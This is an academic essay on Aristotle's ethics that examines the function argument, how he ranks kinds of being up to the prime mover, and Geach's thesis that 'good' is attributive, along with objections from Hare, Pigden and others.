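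Another response denies that Aristotle was asking about benefit. Baker (2015), in *The Concept of Ergon*, takes "the human good" to mean the best thing that human beings can achieve in action. In his view a thing's function (*ergon*) is sometimes an activity and sometimes a product. A flautist's function is a performance, while a sculptor's is a sculpture and a builder's is a house. A sculptor's excellent achievement is an excellent sculpture, which need not be good for him. This reading removes the fallacy. But Aristotle also says that happiness makes a life desirable and lacking in nothing, and we would expect such a life to be good for the person living it. The reading needs a further argument to show that the best thing she can achieve will give her such a life.

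Aristotle narrows the gap in the next chapter, where he compares his definition with common opinion. He says that someone who loves justice enjoys acting justly, as someone who loves horses enjoys horses, so a virtuous life is pleasant in itself and needs no added amusements. He even says that a man who doesn't enjoy generous actions isn't generous. If he is right, good human beings at least enjoy being good. But people who love cheating presumably enjoy cheating too. Aristotle answers that most people's pleasures conflict because they are not pleasant by nature, whereas virtuous actions are. A reader who doubts that virtue is good for us will want to know how Aristotle can tell which things are pleasant by nature.

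According to Lee, Aristotle avoids the problem in the *Eudemian Ethics*. He begins with all the goods that human beings can achieve, divides them in two, keeps the better part and repeats. He ranks goods in the soul above goods outside it, and activities above the states from which they arise. After six divisions, only the activity of complete virtue over a complete life remains. Because he is looking for the best achievable good throughout, he never has to infer what is good for a human being from what makes a human being good. But each division depends on a judgement about which part is better. Someone who thinks that her children's happiness matters more than anything in her own soul will reject the first division.

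### Must the function be ours alone?

Aristotle's demand for a function peculiar (*idion*) to human beings is also controversial. An obvious objection is that nobody would call gambling or cooking the human function, though only humans do them. Aristotle has a good reply, because he considers only a short list of ways of being alive (feeding and growing, perceiving, and reasoning) and rules out those that other creatures share. Gambling isn't on the list because it is just one of the things that creatures with reason can do.

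The gods are a harder case because Aristotle thinks that they contemplate. If other beings also reason, reason isn't peculiar to human beings, and by his own test it can't be our function.

One solution is to say that only human beings need reason for practical purposes. Gods have no debts to pay or tempers to control, and animals have tempers but can't use reason to control them. Baker reports that H. H. Joachim took the rational life in this passage to be only practical. This reading would make our function peculiar to us, but it would exclude contemplation, which Aristotle puts at the centre of the happiest life in Book X. Most commentators therefore think that Aristotle includes theoretical reasoning too, and Baker counts contemplation on its own as an exercise of the human function.

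It is simpler to suppose that Aristotle means peculiar in comparison with plants and animals, since he mentions no other living things in the passage. In the *Topics* he allows that something can be peculiar to a kind relative to some other kinds, even if not to all. His example is having two feet, which distinguishes human beings from horses and dogs, though birds also have two feet.

There is another reason to prefer the weaker reading of "peculiar". Suppose that travellers discovered an island of reasoning birds. If a function had to be strictly peculiar, we would learn that reason had never been our function, and we would have to revise our account of the human good although nothing about human beings had changed. Plato's definition has a similar problem, because it allows a thing to lose its function to something that does the work better, and gods presumably reason better than we do.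 Aristotle doesn't use that part of the definition here. On the weaker reading, a good human being is still one who reasons well, even if gods reason better.

The weaker reading raises the question of why perception shouldn't count too. If we can share our function with gods, it seems arbitrary to say we can't share it with horses, especially as Aristotle has just listed sight among the things worth pursuing for themselves. He could answer that he is looking for the activity around which a human life is organised, not everything good in it. That is a sensible project, but the peculiarity requirement isn't enough to identify that activity.

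### Human goods and the goods of other kinds

Aristotle rejects perception as the human function because animals share it, and he doesn't say in this passage that it is inferior. Harris Rackham's translation of the *Nicomachean Ethics* can suggest that Aristotle is already ranking human beings above animals, because it puts the life of perception "next in the scale" after nutrition. Baker translates the same words simply as "what follows".

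We can make a similar argument about horses, as Philippa Foot later did about plants and animals in her modern version of Aristotle's argument. A good horse sees, runs and feeds well. If flourishing as a member of a kind means performing that kind's function well, then a horse flourishes by doing these things. We don't have to compare the horse's good with ours, and being unable to do geometry doesn't make it a worse horse.

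Aristotle's wording is just as restricted, since his conclusion is about "the human good". Boise State University's reconstruction of the argument begins with the premise that the good for anything depends on its own distinctive function, so there are as many goods as functions. Lee finds a similar restriction in the *Eudemian Ethics*, where Aristotle says that each thing strives for its own good. Lee takes "good" there to mean good for a kind of thing, not good from the point of view of the universe. Someone could therefore accept the argument up to the words "in accordance with virtue" and still believe that horses are better than human beings, or that the comparison makes no sense.

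### The best virtue

Aristotle then says that if there are several virtues, the human good is activity in accordance with "the best and most complete". These words are harder to read as applying only to one kind, and he doesn't say what makes one virtue better than another.

"Complete" translates *teleios*, which is related to the Greek word for "end" and can also mean "final" or "perfect". On one interpretation, the most complete virtue is the whole set of human virtues. J. L. Ackrill argued that this is the only conclusion Aristotle is entitled to, because the human function includes rational activity of every sort. Lawrence, who favours a different interpretation, offers an analogy in support of this one. Sight can be defective in various ways, and an eye must avoid them all to see perfectly. If the best virtue is the whole set, human nature can supply the standard. Having all the virtues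 is better than having only some, so we don't have to rank courage against wisdom.

Other scholars think that Aristotle means a single virtue, theoretical wisdom (*sophia*), which perfects the kind of thinking that aims only at understanding. Ackrill complained that nothing earlier in the passage justifies this restriction. Baker replies that Aristotle is adding a new requirement, since the best human achievement may be better than one that is merely excellent. He compares it to a poet's best achievement, which will be a well-made poem but, if there are several genres, will also belong to the best one, which Aristotle thinks is tragedy. The best sculpture likewise needs the noblest subject, so an excellent sculpture of a mouse is not as good as an excellent one of a human being.

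These comparisons depend on more than skill. An epic can meet every standard for an epic and still, in Aristotle's opinion, belong to a lesser genre than tragedy. Perhaps tragedy ranks higher by a standard that applies to all poems, if it better achieves a purpose they all share. But the sculpture of the mouse may have no faults as a sculpture. If it is worth less because of its subject, that must be because human beings are nobler than mice, which sculptors don't learn from their craft.

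Aristotle's remarks about ends suggest a way to rank the human virtues without going beyond human life. Earlier in the chapter he says that an end we choose only for itself is more final than one we also choose as a means. In Book X he says that in practical activity we aim to some extent at a result beyond the action, as when a general fights to secure peace, whereas in contemplation we aim at nothing further. So we might call theoretical wisdom the best virtue because the others serve it and it serves none of them. This ranking concerns only the place of each activity in a human life. But a game of draughts needn't serve anything further either, and Aristotle doesn't think skill at draughts is our best virtue. He still has to explain why contemplation is better than the other things we do for their own sake.

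Book I does not settle which interpretation is right. Aristotle writes "if there are several", and Baker concedes that only the later books let us be confident that Aristotle means one virtue to the exclusion of the others. On Baker's reading of the *Eudemian Ethics*, complete virtue is nobility-and-goodness (*kalokagathia*), a single virtue made up of all the rest. If Aristotle had kept to that view, he could have based his account of happiness on human nature alone.

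In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, however, Aristotle ranks theoretical wisdom above practical wisdom, and it is hard to see how the kind "human being" could justify that ranking. Justice and courage are at least as characteristic of human life as contemplation, which we share with the gods. Baker (2017), in *The Metaphysics of Goodness in the Ethics of Aristotle*, traces the ranking of the two kinds of wisdom to a ranking of the things they concern. Practical wisdom concerns human affairs, and Aristotle thinks the universe contains better things than human beings.

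## How can Aristotle say that some kinds of being are better than others?

In Book VI, chapter 7 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle argues that theoretical wisdom is a better kind of knowledge than practical wisdom, and says that the universe contains better things than human beings. Yet he also says there that what is good varies with the species. White and straight are always the same, but "healthy" and "good" are different for human beings and for fish. A river bed, for example, is a healthy place for a trout to spend the night, but not for a person. Practical wisdom is concerned with the good of whoever has it, so it must vary too, and Aristotle is even willing to attribute it to animals that show foresight about their own lives. If theoretical wisdom were also knowledge of one's own good, each species would need its own, just as no single art of medicine covers all living things.

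Just before this, Aristotle calls it strange to rank practical wisdom above all other knowledge when the universe contains better things than man. He imagines someone replying that man is at least the best of the animals. He doesn't dispute this but says it makes no difference, because other things are far more divine by nature than man, most obviously the bodies that make up the heavens. He adds that early philosophers such as Thales and Anaxagoras had theoretical wisdom without practical wisdom, because they knew remarkable and divine things but not what was good for themselves.

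If "good" differs for humans and for fish, it is hard to see what could make a human being better than a fish, or a star better than either.

### Different goods and a single ranking

Aristotle makes both claims in other works. In *Physics* II.7 he says that a student of nature should explain why a thing is as it is by showing that it is better that way, but he means better for the being of that particular thing, not better without qualification. A bull, for example, has horns because they help it protect itself. *Aristotle's Cosmological Ethics* (Comay del Junco 2020) gives the similar example of a deer's antlers, which Aristotle explains partly by the earthy matter left over when the skeleton has formed and partly by the deer's need for defence. It would be wrong to say that they grow to give birds somewhere to perch.

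Aristotle ranks kinds of being in several works. In *Parts of Animals* I.5 he recommends the study of plants and animals, but admits that they are less honourable and less divine than the heavenly bodies. In *Generation of Animals* II.1 he ranks what is eternal and divine above what can cease to exist, which includes every earthly creature. The most detailed ranking is in *De Caelo* II.12, part of his work on the heavens, where he tries to explain why the planets follow more complicated courses than the fixed stars. He ranks, in descending order, the fixed stars, the planets, human beings, other animals, plants and the elements. He thought that the heavenly bodies were alive, so most of this is a ranking of living things.

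These passages rank kinds, not individuals. In the *Politics* Aristotle says that man is the best of animals when he has virtue, but the worst when cut off from law and justice. Baker explains that Aristotle judges a kind's nature by its sound members, not its corrupted ones. A murderer therefore doesn't count against human nature, just as a lame horse doesn't count against horses.

### A sharp taste and a sharp note

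Aristotle seems to have ruled out ranking kinds of being by goodness. In *Topics* I.15 he offers a test for whether a word is homonymous, meaning that it has different accounts in different uses. The test is whether the things it describes can be more or less so than one another. A taste and a sound may both be sharp, but neither is sharper than the other, and they aren't equally sharp either, so "sharp" is homonymous. *Aristotle on Comparison* (Comay del Junco 2022) gives the example of three-year-old cheddar and F sharp. We can ask which gives a musician more pleasure, but we can't compare them for sharpness. If "good" is like "sharp", we can't compare a human being with a fish for goodness.

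In *Good, Bad, Better, Worse*, Shields presents the difficulty as three claims that can't all be true: "good" does not have a single account, things can be compared in some respect only if the word for that respect has a single account, and good things can be compared as good. Aristotle seems to accept all three. By "compared", Shields means only that things can be put in order, which doesn't require units of goodness.

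Comparisons within human life are less difficult for Aristotle. He can rank wisdom above courage as a good for human beings if "good for human beings" has one account. But he has no such phrase for comparing human beings with stars.

The claim that comparison requires a single account is the weakest of the three, and Aristotle doesn't commit himself to it in the *Topics*. He says there that whatever is synonymous can be compared, which leaves open whether things that aren't synonymous can be compared too.

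The evidence from *Physics* VII.4 is harder to assess. Aristotle asks there whether changes of different sorts, such as growth and movement, can be compared. He says that we can't call a pen, a wine or a high note sharper than the others because they are homonymous. The manuscripts preserve the preceding sentence in two forms. In one, whatever is not synonymous is incomparable, and in the other, whatever is not homonymous is comparable.

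If every shared word were either synonymous or homonymous, the two sentences would have the same consequences, and the ancient commentator Simplicius thought they did. But "healthy" seems to be neither when we say it of a body and of food, because the two accounts differ but one refers to the other. If Aristotle wrote the sentence about synonymy, we can't compare how healthy a body and food are, or how good two things are if "good" works the same way. If he wrote the sentence about homonymy, we can make both comparisons.

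The editor W. D. Ross printed the sentence about synonymy, while Immanuel Bekker had printed the one about homonymy a century earlier. Comay del Junco sides with Bekker. In the rest of the chapter Aristotle discusses homonymy but never synonymy. A few lines later he also asks whether things really are comparable if they are not homonymous, which would be an abrupt question if he had not just said so. According to Simplicius, Alexander of Aphrodisias also had the sentence about homonymy.

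These are good reasons for preferring Bekker's wording, but the later question suggests that Aristotle had doubts about the principle. The chapter therefore gives little reason to think that he allowed comparison wherever words have connected accounts, although it removes the best evidence that he forbade it.

Aristotle treats "healthy" and "good" as homonymous in the *Topics*, but in the *Metaphysics* he says that "being", like "healthy", is said with reference to one thing "and not homonymously". Owen thought that Aristotle had changed his classification by then. Comay del Junco finds this more plausible than Shields's suggestion that Aristotle was excluding only cases where things share a name by chance. If Aristotle still had the older classification in mind in the *Physics*, good things would be incomparable whichever sentence he wrote. However, his examples there are a pen, a wine and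 a note, which are sharp in unconnected senses, so his reason for refusing to compare them needn't apply to health.

### Did Aristotle mean the rankings seriously?

Some scholars have thought that the rankings don't belong to Aristotle's considered view. Werner Jaeger gave the classic version of this explanation in 1923, when he described Aristotle's career as a gradual departure from Plato. Martha Nussbaum argued in 1986 that passages such as those in *De Caelo* and Book VI of the *Ethics* show that Platonism attracted Aristotle at some point or points in his life, although he rejected it in most of his mature ethical and political writing.

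Comay del Junco replies that *Parts of Animals*, which most scholars consider a late work, contains the same ranking. The dates of Aristotle's works are uncertain, so this can't settle the matter. More importantly, Aristotle needs the ranking in Book VI to show that theoretical wisdom is better than practical wisdom, and he relies on a similar comparison when he praises contemplation in Book X. We could dismiss all these passages as Platonic leftovers only by also setting aside his account of the best human life.

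Catherine Osborne has suggested that Aristotle's remarks about human superiority reflect popular prejudice. This might explain a passing comment that man is the best of the animals, but it is a less convincing explanation of *De Caelo*, where he argues for the ranking at length. As Osborne herself points out, that ranking doesn't put human beings at the top. It puts them below the planets, which a prejudice in our own favour would be unlikely to do.

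Allan Gotthelf, who worked on Aristotle's biology, took the good of a living thing to be relative to its kind. According to Baker, he tried to explain away Aristotle's comparisons between kinds. One way to do this would be to read "better" as "able to do more". A horse does what a plant does and can also see, while a human being does what a horse does and can also reason. We could then order living things by their abilities without claiming that any is superior. But the stars don't fit this scheme, because they don't have all our abilities plus further ones.

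Baker objects that no reading of this sort works for Book VI of the *Ethics*, which Gotthelf didn't discuss. Aristotle infers there that the best knowledge is of the best things. If he meant only that the stars last longer than we do, or can do more, it wouldn't follow that knowing about them was better than knowing about ourselves. Baker finds the same principle in the *Rhetoric*, where Aristotle says that a science is more honourable if its object is. Baker explains the principle by Aristotle's view that the intellect knows things through a likeness to them, and so shares in their nature. We may doubt the principle, since understanding gangrene doesn't make a doctor worse. But Aristotle accepts it, and it supports his conclusion only if the stars really are better than human beings.

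### Height and virtue

In a 2015 paper, Shields concluded that Aristotle threatened the rankings he wanted to make by denying that "good" has one account. Shields is a little more hopeful in *Good, Bad, Better, Worse*, where he considers whether analogy or reference to one thing, Aristotle's own suggestions about how good things share a name, could help.

Analogy would let us compare how well things do by their own standards. Shields imagines a woman who is very good at contemplation and a knife that needs sharpening. She is further along the scale of goodness for humans than the knife is along the one for knives, so in a weak sense she is better than the knife. Shields objects that this method brings back a single account of goodness. It also gives the wrong ranking, because a superb trout would be better than an ordinary human being, whereas Aristotle thinks that the human kind is better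 than any kind of fish.

Aristotle argues against a comparison of this sort in *Politics* III.12, while discussing who should hold office. If any kind of superiority gave someone a claim to office, a very tall man could say that he exceeds other people in height by more than his rival exceeds them in virtue. But if some amount of height can outweigh some amount of virtue, Aristotle says, then some other amount of height must exactly equal that amount of virtue. All goods would then be comparable, including height, wealth and freedom, which he thinks is impossible. Comay del Junco takes him to mean that if virtue as such is better than height, no amount of height can equal any amount of virtue, so we can't match one person's height with another's virtue by degree.

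The argument is not completely convincing. If we could measure virtue, we might find that one man is in the top hundredth of the population for height and another is only in the top tenth for virtue. We would understand the comparison, but it would give us no reason to choose the tall man for public office. Similarly, we can't learn whether it is better to be a trout or a human being by finding out how well a trout does by the standards of trout. Aristotle assumes in this passage that virtue is better than height, so he must think that we can rank some goods without matching degrees.

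### Comparison by reference to one thing

Aristotle describes another way of comparing things in the *Protrepticus*, an exhortation to philosophy that survives only in fragments. He says we use "more" both when one thing has a greater amount of something that has a single account and when one thing is prior to another. Thus health is "more good" than healthy things, and what is worth choosing for its own nature is more good than what produces it. He adds that virtue and useful things are not good by the same account.

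Shields objected in earlier work that Aristotle changes the subject. Health and exercise may be healthy in different senses, but Aristotle compares them as good or worth choosing, and those terms could mean the same for both. Comay del Junco answers that "good" itself has a different account in each case, since health is good because of what it is and exercise is good because it produces health. This fits what Aristotle says about virtue and useful things. E. de Strycker thought that the Greek word for "more" means "rather" in this passage, so that Aristotle isn't comparing anything. But Aristotle also says that someone awake is alive "more" than someone asleep, and "rather" would imply there that sleepers aren't alive.

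So one thing can be better than another, even though they are good by different accounts, when the second owes its goodness to the first. That explains why health is better than exercise, but not why a human being is better than a fish, because fish don't owe their goodness to us. Shields has the same worry about Aristotle's other examples. "Medical" has a central use to which the others refer, but we still can't say whether a scalpel is more medical than a textbook. To rank human beings and fish, we need some third thing to which both owe their goodness, and one of them must come closer to it.

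Comay del Junco identifies this third thing as the prime mover, the divine being on which, according to Aristotle, the heavens and nature depend. In Book XII of the *Metaphysics*, Aristotle asks whether the good of the universe is something separate or lies in its order. He answers that it is both, as in an army. An army's good lies in its order and in its general, but more in the general because the order depends on him. Fish, birds and plants do not all have the same place in the order of the universe, but everything is ordered "with reference to one thing", the phrase Aristotle uses to explain "healthy". On Comay del Junco's reading, an account of what is good for any kind of creature must therefore mention the prime mover's goodness and add something peculiar to that kind, while an account of the prime mover's goodness mentions no other creature.

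The prime mover is better than everything else for the same reason that health is better than exercise. Human beings are better than fish because their way of living comes closer to the prime mover's. But humans and fish don't exist for each other's sake, so this ranking doesn't entitle us to use fish for our own ends. Aristotle says in the *Politics* that plants and animals exist for human use, but Comay del Junco denies that the ranking supports this claim.

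The comparison with "healthy" is weakest on its most important point. We can't explain why porridge is healthy without mentioning the health of a body, but an angler can explain what makes a good trout without mentioning god. Baker, who also thinks that other things are good with reference to a divine being, concedes that we seem able to understand any creature's goodness without understanding god's. He suggests that god's goodness need not be part of the account, provided that it follows from the goodness of other things. The concession is sensible, but it weakens the parallel. It leaves us with a theory of what makes trout good that might be true even if nobody who calls a trout good has ever thought of it.

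### The horse and the unicorn

Baker reaches a divine standard in a different way. He argues that Aristotle believes in plain goodness, partly on the basis of a remark in *Eudemian Ethics* VII.2. Aristotle says there that if something is good by nature, its virtue is simply good, whereas the virtue of anything else is good only relative to that thing. He counts human beings among the things that are good by nature. Aristotle can hardly mean only that human beings have their own standard, because every kind has one.

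In *Metaphysics* Delta 16, Aristotle says that a doctor or a flautist is perfect when he lacks nothing of the virtue that belongs to his profession, and that we transfer the word to bad things when we speak of a perfect thief or a good one. Baker concludes that for Aristotle a thing is good of its kind, in the proper sense, only if the kind itself is good. This departs from ordinary usage, in which any skilful thief is a good thief.

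The remark about virtues that are "simply good" is weaker evidence than it looks. Shields points out in *Good, Bad, Better, Worse* that Aristotle uses "without qualification" both strictly and loosely. We can say that health is good without qualification and still think it would be bad if a mad tyrant recovered. The passage about the thief is harder to explain away, since Aristotle seems to judge the kind "thief" by a standard that doesn't come from thieving.

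Baker's last piece of evidence is *Nicomachean Ethics* I.12, where Aristotle asks whether we should praise happiness or honour it. We praise things for their relation to something else, as we praise justice for the actions it leads to. The best things are therefore above praise, and praising the gods is comical because it means measuring them by their relation to us. Aristotle approves of an argument by the mathematician Eudoxus, who noticed that nobody praises pleasure, although it is good. Eudoxus inferred that pleasure must be like god and the good, the standards by which we judge everything else. Baker thinks there are two scales here, and that happiness is the best thing human beings can achieve while god is the best thing of all. He also thinks happiness gets its value from god. That is possible, but Aristotle doesn't say so in this chapter.

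Even if some kinds are simply good, we still need to know how one could be better than another. Baker argues that a standard must be an end that the things we judge aim at. We can call an eye defective if it sees badly, and rank one eye above another, because eyes are for seeing. Horses and cats don't aim at being unicorns, so we can't call a horse defective for lacking a horn, or rank horses above cats for looking more like unicorns.

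Aristotle is entitled to rank stars above human beings, and human beings above other animals, only if they all aim at the same thing. That thing must be the best being, because we could measure anything less against a further standard. It must also exist, because a horse has no real relation to an imaginary animal. Baker thinks an imaginary god would be no more useful as a standard than a unicorn.

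Enrico Berti and others have objected that god can't be an end for other creatures, because an end must be achievable and no creature can achieve god. Baker replies that these creatures aim at being like god. An incurable patient can't become healthy, but he can aim at the healthiest state he can still reach, and that state is worth having because it resembles health. The reply seems fair, though we know that the patient wants to be well, and it is much less obvious that a fish aims at being like god.

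### What the ranking requires

On both Baker's and Comay del Junco's readings, then, the ranking needs a divine first being at which every kind aims. This being must be good without owing its goodness to anything else, and other things must be able to resemble it more or less closely. It doesn't have to have made the world or take any interest in it. Aristotle describes this being as an eternal mind, without parts, whose activity is thinking. In *De Anima* II.4 he says that all living things desire to share in the eternal and divine as far as they can. Since a trout can't live for ever, it shares in the eternal by producing other trout.

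It is unclear how to measure closeness to such a being. According to Comay del Junco, the fixed stars outrank the planets because their motion is simpler, the stars outrank us because they are eternal, and we outrank other animals because we have reason. These three ways of resembling god may conflict. If god is a mind, a mathematician who thinks for an hour and eventually dies might seem closer to god than a star that goes round for ever. Aristotle could answer that the stars think too, since he believes they are alive. But if simplicity counts, a plant that only feeds and reproduces should rank above a human being. He would presumably reply that a plant's life is simple because it achieves so little, while god's is simple because it lacks nothing. That is reasonable, but it assumes we already know which lives achieve more.

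Comay del Junco reduces the difficulty by limiting the ranking to broad groups. Plants come lowest, followed by animals, human beings, the stars and the prime mover. Gorillas don't rank above goldfish, because all non-human animals imitate the prime mover in the same way, by feeding, reproducing and perceiving. This makes the ranking easier to believe, but it also implies that gorillas and goldfish are ultimately good in the same way, which is hard to reconcile with Aristotle's remark in Book VI that the good of each species is different.

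The solution also brings Aristotle closer to Plato. Baker writes that each being is good just to the extent that it is godlike, which sounds like a single scale for everything. Comay del Junco accepts that Aristotle keeps the core of Plato's idea that good things imitate a pattern, and Shields agrees that comparison by reference to one thing would leave Aristotle nearer to Plato than his criticisms suggest. Aristotle can still say that his standard is a living being, not a quality shared by all good things, and that each kind imitates it in its own way. But a Platonist who wanted the Form of the Good as a measure for comparing things could fairly say that Aristotle's standard largely serves that purpose.

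Baker claims that Aristotle needs a best being to make the judgement that human beings are the best of the animals consistent with the rest of his philosophy. He doesn't claim that everyone who makes this judgement must believe in god. Whether something else could support it is a separate question. A biologist who thinks that trout reproduce without aiming at anything eternal rejects the end that trout were supposed to share with us. If she still ranks trout below us because they can't reason, she needs to explain why this is fairer than ranking horses below unicorns because horses have no horn.

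## Does the word "good" need a noun? Geach's argument

In *Good and Evil* (1956), Geach argued that nothing is just good or bad. A thing can only be a good or bad something, and until we know what the something is, we don't know what the speaker means. A biologist who ranks trout below human beings, for example, thinks that we are better than they are, but she hasn't said what we are better at, or better as. If Geach is right, his argument can fill the gap in Aristotle's argument from the categories.

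### Red cars and big fleas

Geach took the terms "attributive" and "predicative" from grammar. Grammarians call "red" attributive in "a red book", where it comes before its noun, and predicative in "this book is red", where it comes after the verb. Geach used the terms for a logical distinction instead. In his sense, an adjective is predicative if the phrase containing it can be split into two claims, and otherwise it is attributive. "Red" is predicative because "this is a red book" splits into "this is a book" and "this is red".

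"Big" is attributive. If "this is a big flea" meant that the thing is a flea and is big, a big flea would be a big animal. "Forged" is attributive for a different reason. "This is a forged banknote" can't mean that the thing is a banknote and is forged, because a forged banknote isn't a banknote.

Geach thought that "bad" was a little like "forged", because we can't infer from the fact that food supports life that bad food does. "Good" isn't like that, because good food does whatever food as such does. So he used a second test, which depends on pooling independent information. Suppose one man sees that a distant object is red but can't make out what it is. His colour-blind friend has sharper eyes and sees that it is a car. Together they know that it is a red car. Two observers couldn't discover that something was a good car by one finding out that it was good and the other that it was a car.

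The second test helps to explain the first. Some critics have asked what is wrong with translating "this is a good car" as "this is a car and it is good", which sounds natural enough. Danielsson (2007), in *On Geach on Good*, answers that the two halves must be independent, but "it is good" still depends on "car". On his reading, calling something a good car presupposes that it is a car, so if it turns out to be a cardboard model, the statement is neither true nor false. The noun that "good" depends on needn't be the one in the sentence. Someone who calls Quine a good American during a conversation about philosophers may mean that he was an American and a good philosopher.

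Geach thinks "good" depends on a common noun even when the sentence contains only a name, as in "Seggie is good." He imagines overhearing this name in a country house. We can't follow the conversation unless we know whether Seggie is a man, a Highland stream, a village or a dog. If he is a man, the sentence probably means that he is a good man, though among hunters it might mean that he is a good deer-stalker.

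### Moore and the Oxford philosophers

Geach had two groups of opponents. He called the first the Objectivists, and the best known of them was G. E. Moore. In *Principia Ethica* (1903), Moore held that "good" stands for a simple property that nobody can define. He also thought it was non-natural, meaning roughly that it isn't the sort of property the sciences study. He said that anyone who identified goodness with a natural property, such as being pleasant, committed the "naturalistic fallacy". The Objectivists didn't deny that "good" is attributive in "a good knife", but they thought it was predicative in "pleasure is good", and that ethics is about this second use.

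Geach complained that nobody had explained what a non-natural property is. He compared the Objectivists to someone who hears a proof that the number 7 is not a written figure and replies that it is a non-natural figure. One Objectivist had claimed that ambiguities in the word "good" misled Aristotle. Geach replied that Aristotle wrote in Greek, and that it would be a remarkable coincidence if the Greek word had the same ambiguities. He thought it more likely that both words express a single concept, which seems muddled only to people who expect it to work like "red".

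His other opponents were the moral philosophers then at Oxford. They agreed with most of this but held that we use "good" mainly to commend things, a view that *Meaning and Deeds* traces chiefly to R. M. Hare. On this view, "that is a good book" means something like "I recommend that book". Geach replied that we can call a man a good burglar without recommending him. Similarly, someone who cares nothing for cricket but understands the game can explain what a good batting wicket is.

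The Oxford philosophers argued that a good knife has one set of qualities and a good stomach has another, so if "good" described things, its meaning would change from noun to noun. Since the word isn't that ambiguous, they concluded that the part of its meaning that stays the same must be the commendation.

Geach answered with an analogy from arithmetic. "Square of" always means the same thing, even though squaring 2 doubles it and squaring 3 triples it. The square of a given number also doesn't depend on anyone's tastes. In the same way, "good" can have one meaning for knives and stomachs, although different qualities make them good.

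This reply to the Oxford argument is convincing, but the analogy is incomplete. "Square of" has a constant meaning because it follows a rule, which is to multiply the number by itself. Pigden, in *Geach on 'Good'* (1990), objects that Geach never states the rule for "good". He suggests the rule that a good X is or does, to a high or satisfactory degree, what Xs are required to be or do. These requirements may come from custom, morality, the thing's purpose or the speaker's wishes.

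### Was Caesar's murder a bad event?

According to Geach, nouns like "thing" and "event" are too empty to provide a standard for what counts as the same one again or for what makes one good. His example is the murder of Caesar. It was bad for Caesar as a living organism, but it was a good fate for someone who hoped that people would worship him as a god, and we can also call it a good or bad act by the murderers. Geach thought it senseless to ask whether it was a good or bad event.

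If Geach is right, many sentences of the form "it would be better if this happened" are unfinished. Suppose an official says it would be better if a river were dammed. She may mean that the dam would be better for the people downstream, or that building it would be a better decision than doing nothing. Both make sense. But suppose the dam would help the farmers and ruin the fishermen, and she says it would still be better overall. There is nobody for whom it is better overall. She could call it the better policy, which supplies a noun, but if we ask what makes it better, she will probably say that it has better results.

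Philippa Foot later used Geach's point against utilitarianism, the view that we should bring about the best outcomes. But as Pigden observes, she was willing to speak of good outcomes herself, and "outcome" seems no less empty than "event".

It is also doubtful that emptiness is the real trouble. "Pebble" is a specific noun, and we can usually tell whether this is the pebble we picked up yesterday, but we have no idea what a good pebble would be. Joseph Raz made this point about pebbles, streams, hail and photons. So a noun can identify a thing without supplying a standard for judging it. People who say that last year's earthquake was bad mean that it was bad for the people who lived there, not that it was a poor specimen, so using a more specific noun than "event" isn't what makes their remark intelligible. Judith Jarvis Thomson later extended Geach's account to cover things that are good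 for someone or good to eat, though Danielsson thinks we can restore the noun by calling apples good things to eat.

### A missile that is simply bad

Pigden's main objection is that Geach's tests can't show that "good" is always attributive. Suppose the word also has a predicative use. We would still naturally read "a good car" attributively, so "it is a car" and "it is good", with "good" used predicatively, would not together imply "it is a good car". The tests would therefore give the results Geach reports even if Moore was right about "pleasure is good". They show only that "good" is attributive in phrases like "a good car", which the Objectivists already accepted.

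The same goes for Knowles's (2022) explanation in *Geach's "Good" and "Bad", Attributive After All*. When we call John an American athlete, "American" applies to John, but when we call him a good athlete, "good" applies only to "athlete". This helps us see why "good athlete" doesn't split into "good" and "athlete", but it leaves open whether "good" ever occurs without a noun to modify.

Pigden thinks that "good" and "bad" don't always need a noun. We may believe that a nuclear missile is evil without thinking it a bad missile or a bad weapon, since it may be very efficient. Perhaps it is bad at keeping the peace, but Pigden says that this would be a reason for thinking it bad, not the whole of what we mean. Knowles replies that calling the missile bad has no meaning unless the context supplies a noun such as "weapon" or "peacekeeper". But protesters outside a missile base seem to understand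 one another without settling on a noun. Geach would do better to say that the missile is bad for the people it threatens, or that building it was a bad act. That probably covers most of what the protesters mean, though some of them may insist that they mean more.

Knowles also argues that "good" can't be attributive in some sentences and predicative in others, because these are different sorts of adjective. Peters (2026), in *Geach Is Right, but God Is Good*, gives an example that counts against this. "Red" is normally predicative, but if someone's point is a red herring, it doesn't follow that the point is red or a herring. Knowles adds that someone who was bad in the predicative sense would be bad by nature and so beyond redemption. This doesn't follow, since we can repaint a red car even though "red" is predicative.

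Geach suspected that only philosophers used "good" predicatively, and he saw no reason to assume that their special uses of words meant anything. Pigden replies that people also use it this way in sermons and political debates. He also cites *1066 and All That* (1930), a parody of school textbooks on English history. The book distinguishes Good Kings from Good Men, and also includes Good Things, which may be people or Acts of Parliament. In the *Iliad*, Odysseus says that the rule of many is not a good thing.

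These examples refute the claim that only philosophers talk this way, but most of them are easy to complete. Odysseus means that rule by many is not a good way to run an army, and the textbook writers mean that an Act was good for British liberty or British power. Danielsson proposes that a good thing is always a good something, so "this is a good thing" means that there is some noun for which it is a good one. As it stands, this proposal counts too many things as good. The missile would be a good thing because it is a good missile, and Jack because he is a good thief. Speakers must have a particular noun in mind, or at least a limited range of nouns, and the missile example is a problem because it isn't clear that they do.

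Pigden also tries to explain what "good" could mean on its own. On his account, something is simply good if it is what things are required to be, or does what they are required to do. Often the requirements belong to particular people, as when financiers welcome a counter-revolution, but in Moore's sense of "good" they are nobody's in particular. Pigden finds this idea intelligible but thinks that there are no such requirements, and so that nothing is good in Moore's sense. He compares non-natural properties to phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought escaped from burning things. The word "phlogiston" made sense even though there was no such substance.

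When the biologist says that human beings are simply better than trout, Pigden can understand her and disagree, whereas Geach must ask, "Better what?" Danielsson sides with Geach and argues that "better" needs a noun too. If Pigden is right, grammar can't settle the dispute, and the biologist's opponents must argue that the requirements don't exist.

### Does "human being" set a standard?

Hare replied to Geach in 1957. According to Knowles, he agreed that "good" is attributive but distinguished functional nouns, such as "knife", from other nouns. If we understand a functional noun, we know what the thing does or is for and so how to judge it, and "good" can describe it. Other nouns contain no standard, and Hare thought "good" must commend when used with them.

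Hare also used one of Geach's claims against him. Geach had said it is part of the meaning of the words that someone who wants an A will normally choose a good A. According to Pigden, Hare replied that "good" must then guide action, and that a word can guide action only if it is at least partly prescriptive, meaning that it is used to tell people what to do.

Pigden thinks Hare's retort was fair, because Geach hadn't explained how a description could guide choice. But he thinks it can be explained. To call a fly-spray good is to describe it as killing flies without harming people. Most people who buy fly-spray want that, so the description guides their choice. It won't guide someone who wants something else, just as a murderer might prefer a bad breadknife. Hare therefore found a gap in Geach's account, but he didn't show that "good" is mainly a word for commending.

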